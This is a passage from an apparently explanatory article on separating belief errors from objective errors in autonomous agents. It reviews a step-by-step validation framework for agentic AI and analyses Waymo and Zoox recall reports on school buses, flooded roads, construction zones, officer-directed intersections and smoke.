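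The order of the substitutions therefore affects the diagnosis. If an engineer corrects the belief first, the car gets worse until the new collision cost fixes the problem, and the engineer may conclude that the old belief was fine. An engineer who starts with the collision cost sees no change at either step and may conclude that nothing was wrong. Testing every combination on more than one reading avoids both mistakes. The last column of the table gives the true average cost over all approaches.

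| Belief | Collision cost | After a detection | After a silent reading | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 1,000 | Stop | Continue | 102 |
| Correct | 1,000 | Slow | Continue | 136 |
| Too high | 100,000 | Stop | Stop | 12 |
| Correct | 100,000 | Stop | Slow | 10.2 |

The errors cancel only after a detection. On the 93% of approaches with no detection, the faulty car drives on when it should slow. Over all approaches, the error in the collision cost is more serious than the error in the belief. Correcting the collision cost alone removes 98% of the avoidable cost, while correcting the belief alone raises the average cost by a third.

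Correcting the belief lowers the cost by about 2 once the collision cost is right. The Shapley value, game theory's standard way to divide an effect between causes, would be misleading here because it averages each correction's effect over all possible orders of making the corrections. Averaged over both orders, correcting the belief adds 16 to the cost, so an engineer relying on that figure might leave a wrong belief in place.

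Two errors can also each be enough to cause the same failure. If the perception software rounds the belief down to 0 and the collision cost is wrongly set to 10, the car drives on after a detection. It stops only if both errors are corrected, so a test that replaces one step at a time would miss both. Testing every combination of replacements would find them, and three steps give only eight combinations, which a planner can recompute quickly.

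### A framework for checking each step

Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, proposes checking an agent's steps separately, using the POMDP as the template. The framework has four checks:

- Belief: do events that the agent gives a probability of p happen in a share p of cases?
- Forecast: do the predictions go together with what happens next?
- Policy: do the decisions earn more than those of a benchmark?
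- Utility: does the objective match what the organisation wants?

Besides belief, forecast, policy and utility-specification risk, Dixon lists state-space risk, where the model's states leave out a distinction that matters, and parameter risk, where the settings are uncertain. The paper writes the total error as the sum of the first five of these errors. The sum is useful as a checklist, but its terms can't be added because they are of different kinds (one is a difference between probabilities, another a difference between actions). Even their effects on the cost don't add up. At the crossing, correcting the belief alone raises the average cost by 34 and correcting the collision cost alone lowers it by 90, yet correcting both lowers it by 92.

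Dixon tested the framework on an agent that manages a portfolio of seven US shares, a gold fund and a Treasury bond fund. Each month a language model estimated the probabilities of five states of the economy, such as a recession or an AI boom. A forecasting model turned these into expected returns, and an optimiser chose the portfolio. The agent's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility, was 1.68, compared with 1.26 for an equally weighted portfolio of the same assets. The equally weighted portfolio grew faster, at 23.1% a year compared with the agent's 15.9%.

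The belief check found large errors. The language model assigned an average probability of 55% to a crisis and 7% to an AI boom, while crises made up 33% of the months and AI booms 28%. Still, adding these beliefs to a version that used only market data raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.60 to 1.68. Overestimating the risk of a crisis may have offset an error elsewhere, or the gain may have been luck, since the test covers only 18 decisions. Nobody can observe the true state of an economy, so Dixon labelled each month from the returns that followed. This also meant he could remove the beliefs to see what they contributed but couldn't replace them with true ones.

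The utility check is the weakest of the four. It scores the agent by average return minus 3.5 times the variance, which has the same form and risk-aversion setting as the agent's own objective, so it can't show whether that objective suits the investor. On the published figures, an investor with a risk-aversion setting below about 2 would have preferred the equal portfolio's returns to the agent's. The framework is right to check the objective, but the check has to use the investor's own risk preferences.

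### School buses

Robotaxi companies have the logs needed for a substitution test, but outsiders mostly have to rely on recall reports, which in the United States are filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The field for the cause of the defect is blank in Waymo's reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones, and in the smoke report filed by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Some of these reports explain the cause elsewhere.

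The school-bus report is the most informative. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and an extended stop arm, then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October (*ODI Resume*, 2025), and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 release changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as possibly in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. With Waymo's fix, the software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for the bus.

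According to Waymo, the behaviour did not appear with the old prediction method, although the features were already there. With the new ranking, a car should stay put even if it concludes that it is in the way. The record therefore points to both the predictions and the objective. The ranking had been wrong all along but did no harm until the prediction method changed. The report does not establish whether the new predictions were false. If a car really was in a bus's way, its prediction was correct and only the ranking was at fault.

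Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was fully installed and that the total is confidential. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) also reports. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

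The fact that most of the violations came after the fix doesn't show that it failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and about nine months of school followed it. If the cars met the same number of stopped buses each month, about 60% of the violations would come after the fix even if it cut the violation rate by two thirds. Violations per stopped bus would be a better measure, and NHTSA has asked Waymo how often each car encountered a stopped bus.

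At least one later incident also involved a different step. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus picking up students and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident, but it is a preliminary account, and investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

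The false answer was an observation, so the incident suggests that the fault was in the car's belief. But the weight the software gave the answer matters too. Suppose the software had put the probability that the signals were active at 90%. If it assumes that assistants are right 99% of the time, the "No" lowers that probability to 8%. If it assumes they are right 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 50%, and a car whose objective gives enough weight to the danger of passing a school bus should stay where it is. The account doesn't establish what the initial probability was or how much weight the software gave the answer.

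In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and the paths it predicted for others. It also asked for an explanation of each decision and, where the video didn't make the behaviour clear, views of the perception and planning that influenced it. These records are close to the log that a substitution test requires, but NHTSA didn't specifically request the scores of the plans the car rejected, and nobody can recompute the decision without them.

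### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Because the car had detected the water, a complete failure of perception does not explain why it kept going.

Beyond that, the car's action doesn't show which step was at fault. As at the crossing, the car chose slowing over stopping. That choice depends on the probability that the water is too deep, multiplied by the extra risk of losing control by driving into it and by how bad the objective rates losing control. If any one of the three is ten times too low, the product is too, and the car makes the same choice. The recall concerns only faster roads, where stopping is itself more dangerous, but this is only a hint that the objective or the predictions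 also made stopping look worse than it was.

The interim remedy doesn't show which step was at fault either. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, which would work whichever step had failed. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

### Construction zones and closed freeway lanes

A separate recall covers construction zones. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway works, which points to a fault in perception. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo attributed the May events to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction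 zone. The fault in May could therefore have been in the cars' objective, their belief about the road, or both.

Waymo's June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Making all three changes at once may well be the safest course, but we can't tell from the results which one was needed.

Cars then entered closed lanes again, in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three incidents came after Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Official wording quoted in the same article mentions both "improperly recognizing"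 closed lanes and "failing to avoid" them. Like the earlier "and/or", this doesn't show whether the car's belief or its decision was at fault. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It was still working on a remedy in late November.

### An officer's signals and heavy smoke

Waymo filed another recall on the same day in November, for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed an update on 6 November.

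The public account doesn't show which step was at fault. The obvious possibility is that the prediction step of the Bayes filter lost the instruction to wait. That instruction still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer, so the belief that it applies should hardly change. Uber's software made a comparable mistake in the Tempe crash when it dropped an object's history. Alternatively, the car may have kept the instruction but ranked it below something it could still detect, such as a green light, or it may have wrongly predicted what another driver would do.

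The Zoox recall is based on a single event. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where firefighters had not yet put out cones. It drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which covers 105 vehicles, Zoox described the defect as software that may not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke. The hard braking suggests that the car detected something late and reacted once it did. It could also have detected the smoke early and treated it as harmless. Zoox's July update changed both detection and response, so it does not show which step was at fault.

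### Replays that could settle the open questions

The companies could narrow down each of these cases by replacing the first step's output with the correct information and replaying the later steps. If the car still drives on, a later step is at fault, whether or not the first one was. If the car stops, the wrong information was necessary for the bad action, though later steps may contain errors that this replay doesn't reveal.

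| Event | Replacement in the log | If the car now stops or stays put | If it still drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus, autumn 2025 | A person's judgement, from the video, of whether the car was in the way | The car's prediction was false | The ranking was enough to cause the error |
| School bus, January 2026 | "Yes" in place of the assistant's "No" | The error depended on the false answer | The predictions or the ranking are wrong |
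| Flooded road | The measured depth of the water | The car underestimated the depth | It underestimated the danger or gave it too little weight |
| Closed freeway lane | The true positions of the closures | The car failed to recognise them | It gave other hazards too much priority |
| Hidden officer | The officer's last signal, carried forward | The car had lost the signal | It misjudged other traffic or ranked the signal too low |
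| Smoke | "Heavy smoke ahead" from the first image that shows it | The car detected the smoke too late | It didn't treat smoke as a reason to stop |
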